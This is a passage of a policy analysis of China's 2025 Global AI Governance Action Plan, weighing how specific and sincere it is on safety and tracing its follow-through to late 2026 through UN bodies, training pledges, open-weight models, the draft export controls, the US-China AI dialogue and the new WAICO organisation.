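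Concordia AI's reservation about the Chinese plan is more important than its description of the plan as "detailed", because the plan covers many topics but gives few specifics about them. The American plan is more specific. Under it, CAISI is to convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare how they evaluate models. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a government can instruct its own agencies but not other countries'. Still, China could have named one of its ministries as a contact, or offered one of its laboratories as a partner for joint tests, without anybody's permission.

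It is unclear whether Chinese leaders care much about the risks of advanced AI. A month before WAIC, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the conference "an early litmus test" of their engagement. Carnegie suspected that the government backed the safety network CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary published after the conference, concludes that the safety of the most advanced AI is "a secondary priority" to development and growth, both at home and abroad. It bases this more on institutions than on the Action Plan. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, even though it was meant to influence Chinese developers. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese AI company, did not join the second round of voluntary safety commitments. None of the Chinese companies that had signed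 similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

The same commentary also has evidence on the other side. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested for risks with methods close to those used in Britain and the United States, and used the British safety institute's software. CnAISDA's founding document, from February 2025, includes early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A government-backed body was therefore willing to use such language with a foreign audience five months before the Action Plan, which makes the absence of that language from the plan more noticeable.

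The Action Plan devotes one of its thirteen points to safety, which supports the claim that safety comes second to growth. But a government can put growth first and still worry about losing control of AI, and the American plan has much the same order of priorities. The Action Plan is weak evidence either way on whether China is sincere about safety, because its safety proposals require China to give up nothing. Tests of Chinese models would be much better evidence if the results were published and developers faced consequences for failing. Xi's July 2026 remarks on loss of control suggest that China's top leadership was worried about it by then.

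### State control or a fair share

Basu sees the plan as part of a longer shift in how China seeks influence abroad. For years, he argues, China gained influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems. Now it also wants to change the norms by which governments judge AI, putting state control ahead of individual liberty. In his account, training courses and cheap technology build China's material power, while its language at the UN makes its approach to governance look legitimate. His example is a Chinese language model that might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it.

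Parts of the text fit this reading. The plan, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers twice to national sovereignty and calls for a "multilateral" system, but never mentions human rights or free expression. Iria Puyosa of the Atlantic Council adds that phrases like the "orderly and free flow" of data often signal a wish to keep data under state control.

Other parts of the plan fit this argument poorly. The plan does not call on any government to censor, and it includes general language protecting privacy and opposing discrimination. It also drops the 2023 Initiative's language on interference, which was far more useful to a censor than anything in the new text. Mok's version of the argument, that companies and civil society would get "little to no say", goes somewhat too far, since the plan invites both to take part, though without a vote. Most of Basu's evidence comes from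 China's exports and its earlier diplomacy over the internet. If he is right, the plan is a small part of a pattern that one could not infer from the plan alone.

Zhang and Chen give the Chinese answer, presenting China's proposals as a response to "the call of the Global South" for access to AI and a fair share of its benefits. The consensus behind the 2024 UN resolution on capacity building indicates that this demand is real, but that doesn't refute Basu's argument. A government may want both cheap data centres and more control over its citizens, and China may sincerely offer the first while benefiting from the second.

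Basu finds that the Global South has not fully accepted China's vision. Developing countries use some Chinese products and attend the seminars, he writes, but have "not explicitly endorsed" the diplomatic push, and many also see value in human rights safeguards. "Not explicitly endorsed" may be slightly too strong for Africa's governments. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, African countries welcomed the 2023 Initiative, opposed technological monopolies and backed the UN as the main channel, according to Lingua Sinica's *African Nations Pledge AI Cooperation with China*. That welcome predates the Action Plan and came in a package with 20 Chinese-supported digital projects, so it is hard to tell how much the governments cared about the principles.

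Commentators in these countries disagree with one another as much as Western ones do. In Kenya, Adhere (2026) writes in *Africa needs strong AI governance framework to harness technology* that Africa can learn from China's long-term planning and low-cost models, and lists surveillance and predictive policing among the features of the Chinese approach. African and Latin American digital rights groups are cautious because of that surveillance and policing. Puyosa reports that they often criticise their governments for adopting data rules influenced by China, because state control of citizens' data makes repression easier.

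Indian writers worry more about dependence and India's own standing. In *Navigating the US–China AI divide*, published in a nationalist weekly, Kulkarni (2025) expects China to win through adoption and market share rather than invention. Wu, in Shanghai, reads China's strategy in almost the same way but hopes it will spread the benefits of AI, while to Kulkarni it looks like a way to open markets for Chinese firms and tie customers to them. The plan's events for matching buyers with suppliers lend some support to Kulkarni's view, although the text doesn't favour Chinese suppliers. Kulkarni wants India to export its own digital public infrastructure and AI tools that run on ordinary local computers, and to work with other countries on common standards.

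The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) criticised India for standing aside while other countries formed alliances around AI. On that view, a country that distrusts China's proposals has even more reason to take part when others discuss them.

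## Carrying out the plan, August 2025 to December 2026

By December 2026 there had been activity on all the plan's main subjects, but little of it clearly came from the plan. The nearest thing to a progress report is the July 2026 study by Yao and a team at Fudan University. The team works at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which dates from WAIC 2025, so the team has some interest in showing that the conference had results. The study describes China's open-source models, training courses and infrastructure projects abroad as "centered on" the Action Plan. The plan may have given such work a common label, but the work began earlier. The Foreign Ministry held its first training workshop in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its well-known R1 model in early 2025.

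### The United Nations

In August 2025, a month after China released the plan, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which set up the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue. The plan supports both, but they would very probably exist without it, because member states had already agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

The panel has 40 experts from a range of regions and disciplines. Its assessments are meant to be independent, so China, like any other government, can do little to influence them.

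The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report for the Asia Society, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) call it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. The Dialogue had received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building. China had therefore judged well what governments wanted, although the consensus behind its 2024 resolution had already shown this.

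UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the Dialogue to promote a Global Fund for AI, which would cover skills, data and affordable computing power. The Action Plan provides no funding, so such a fund could do more for the plan's twelfth point than anything in the text. Guterres also said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. China is one of them, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its nomination is a modest but concrete contribution to the UN track.

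China also continued to gather support elsewhere for the UN's role. Yao notes that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a group of mostly Asian states that includes China, Russia and India, reaffirmed the UN's central coordinating role in its Tianjin Declaration. That is close to the plan's "main channel", but the phrase and the policy both predate the plan.

### Training and weather warnings

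China held another capacity-building workshop in October 2025, with 38 participants from 21 countries. The workshop in Beijing that May was about the same size but drew people from 35 countries.

Xi Jinping made a much larger offer in his speech at WAIC in July 2026. Caixin Global lists three promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries
- centres for cooperation on using AI, set up with regional blocs including the African Union, the Arab League, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the Latin American group CELAC
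- the installation of MAZU, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries

The training promise is useful because outsiders can count the places. China would need about 130 workshops the size of October's to fill them, or 26 a year, which would be a large increase. But the number of places doesn't show how much training each one involves, which could be a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory.

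Yao's team argues that cooperation should go beyond "equipment procurement, platform access, or short-term training" and leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, language models and tools for testing safety. By that demanding standard, courses are only a start. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, similarly asked at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power. None of Xi's three promises directly provides either.

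MAZU fits the Action Plan's seventh point, on using AI for climate problems. China's weather service launched it at the same ceremony as the plan in July 2025, so it is not a result of the plan. The figure of 30 countries is a target, not the number already using the system.

South Africa also offered help, using its 2025 presidency of the G20 to plan five AI innovation centres across Africa for farming, health care, education and other public services. The Action Plan encourages all leading AI countries to assist developing ones, but there is no sign that it prompted South Africa's project.

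### Open models and export controls

Chinese companies had more effect abroad in open source than in any other subject in the plan. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes the global adoption of Chinese open-weight models as widespread and says it may change who has access to AI and whom they depend on for it.

According to Yao, for example, the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory in Malaysia has adapted models from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Yao's team calls the result a "sovereign" AI system. Malaysia can keep its data at home and change the models as it likes, but it still depends on a supplier for the chips.

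The companies had their own reasons to publish models, which would apply even without the Action Plan. Graylin, who visited several of them around WAIC 2026, found that Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so growth has to come from abroad. Tech Policy Press adds that an open release attracts investors and talent and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. It also suits a company with too few chips to serve many users while training its next model.

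In July 2026, days after Xi had praised openness in Shanghai, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models. He saw three possible explanations: the laboratories had not heard yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction would be narrower than a general move away from open weights.

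The third explanation now looks best. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of controlled technology exports, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (Announcement No. 48). The draft would add 23 AI technologies to the list, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It would ban the export of some, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export others, such as AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

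Suppose a health ministry abroad wants to use a Chinese model that contains one of the licensed technologies. From the commerce ministry's explanation to Xinhua, the rules would work roughly like this:

- If the ministry uses the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, the developer needs no export licence.
- If the technology is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper, it falls outside the controls.
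- If the developer wants to make the technology open source for the first time, it applies for an automatic licence, which officials would grant more or less on filing.
- If the developer installs the model on the ministry's own servers, it needs a normal licence, unless an exception applies.

The controls would therefore most affect private transfers of technology. AI Safety in China (2026), Concordia AI's newsletter, summarised them as "not the end of open weight". However, even an automatic licence gives the government notice of a release and some opportunity to object.

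The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including when they sell a foreign buyer the technology or the company that owns it.

The Action Plan promised an open flow of "non-sensitive" resources without defining the term, and the draft's list shows part of what China considers sensitive. The draft is formally compatible with the plan but in tension with its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The United States also raised a barrier that month, when it ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the order.

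The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thinks China could also introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models, sorting them by risk. The Action Plan proposes to explore tiered management for AI in general, so this would be one of the few cases where a later policy closely followed the Plan's wording, although the idea goes back to the 2023 Initiative.

### Safety rules and the dialogue with the United States

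China's main new safety document in 2025 was version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September. It comes from TC260, a technical standards committee connected to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without passing new binding rules. The first version appeared in 2024, so an update was due regardless of the Action Plan.

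Version 2.0 covers risks that the plan omits. It warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and it discusses AI's effect on jobs at greater length. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the warning about open-source misuse a significant development but found the remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to better assessment of how security flaws spread between models. TC260 had produced a version 3.0 by September 2026. That month, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks, two of the subjects missing from the Action Plan.

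The largest diplomatic step on safety took place outside the UN. When President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. The two governments had last held such talks in May 2024, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the agreement as a promise to end a two-year freeze.

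Before the leaders' next summit in September, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, found little public information about the dialogue and low trust on both sides. But that month the two governments set up the dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The incident channel resembles the plan's proposals for sharing threat information and responding to emergencies, but unlike those proposals, it has two governments that have agreed to use it. It grew out of meetings between Xi and Trump and is a private line between the two strongest AI powers, whereas the plan describes an arrangement for all countries.

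There was less progress on shared testing. The plan proposed platforms through which countries would accept one another's safety assessments, but no such platform is known to exist. The idea has support. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai raised, unprompted, an international standard for testing AI modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at one session on advanced AI suggested that countries could cooperate without common laws if they shared test suites, a vocabulary for incidents and a format for reporting them. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to prevent collisions between the American and Soviet navies, as a precedent. Guterres also asked for mutually recognised standards for testing models.

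A foreign government would first need to know whose tests to recognise. In the same Asia Society report, Triolo describes a growing network of Chinese testers with no single body in charge. He considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most capable of them. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. But the lab also develops its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. A country relying on its results would be trusting a lab that competes with the companies it tests and may have seen only what those companies chose to show it.

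Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference but formed different views of how seriously China takes these risks. Triolo saw a "major evolution" in thinking since 2025 and called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Graylin found that companies mostly treat safety as complying with rules, and that regulators still focus on controlling information. Both may be right, since Triolo's evidence comes largely from research institutes and the leadership, and Graylin's from companies and people close to the regulators.

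### WAICO

WAICO is the most visible Chinese project to have followed the Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on the day the plan was released, but separately from it.

Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that he wanted the organisation to promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Details were still sparse at that stage, according to AI Safety in China.

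On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its general aim is to keep the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, is more specific. It lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical systems among the objectives, and gives three main functions:

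- harmonising technical standards
- making AI systems work with one another
- supporting open-source development

The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

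Eight more countries signed about two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

After signing an agreement of this kind, many countries need their parliaments to approve it. China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first member to do so. Xinhua reports him saying that China would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the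 Global South. In early November, WAICO had a headquarters city, 38 founding members and one ratification, and China still described it as in preparation.

Graylin sets out two ways of understanding WAICO. In the first, it competes with the UN's work on AI governance. China would use it to set standards and make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and the absence of Western democracies would be intentional. In the second, WAICO complements the UN's work. Its agenda of training, computing power and data for poorer countries closely matches that of the proposed Global Fund for AI, so WAICO and the fund could work together.

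Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO would do. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on testing, since a boycott would leave that work to China.

There is some evidence for rivalry in WAICO's functions. The Action Plan left technical standards to the ITU and two other established bodies, and an organisation that harmonises standards could easily compete with them. The draft export controls also suggest rivalry. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that it would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports needed for capacity building, shared technology and joint rule-making among WAICO members. If the final rules keep this provision, countries will have a practical reason to join, and those outside will get less favourable treatment. The Action Plan does not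 distinguish between developing countries in this way.

Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He would have been unlikely to come if he saw WAICO mainly as a threat to the UN's work, though his presence did not make it a UN body.

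WAICO may also matter less than either reading implies. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, calls China's record with technology governance organisations "patchy at best" and points to several Chinese-led platforms that were later abandoned. A work programme with a budget would be the first good evidence that WAICO will do better.

### The action plans of July 2026

China released two further action plans at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Each covers part of what the 2025 plan covered and has ministry backing.

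The first, from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments, covers international AI cooperation. China Daily reports that it has measures in eight areas, including data, computing power, open source, applications and training. Much of this repeats points 4, 5, 6 and 12 of the Action Plan, including the call for countries to build open-source communities together. The main difference is that foreign governments now know which Chinese ministry to contact. The commission's plan concentrates on development, where China has the most to offer and sell.

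CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the second plan, on AI ethics, was drawn up under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and others, within the framework of the Global Digital Compact. Its subjects include ethical oversight from a system's design to its use, regulation according to risk, and the responsibilities of AI developers and deployers. The ethics plan therefore brings back ethics review and accountability, which the Action Plan had dropped. It also addresses the interests of older and disabled people, in addition to those of women and children, which the Action Plan already covered. It would add AI ethics to China's national education system.

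The industry ministry said it would work with international organisations to support the ethics plan. The new documents share the Action Plan's subjects, its conference and much of its language, but neither China Daily nor CADE describes them as carrying it out.
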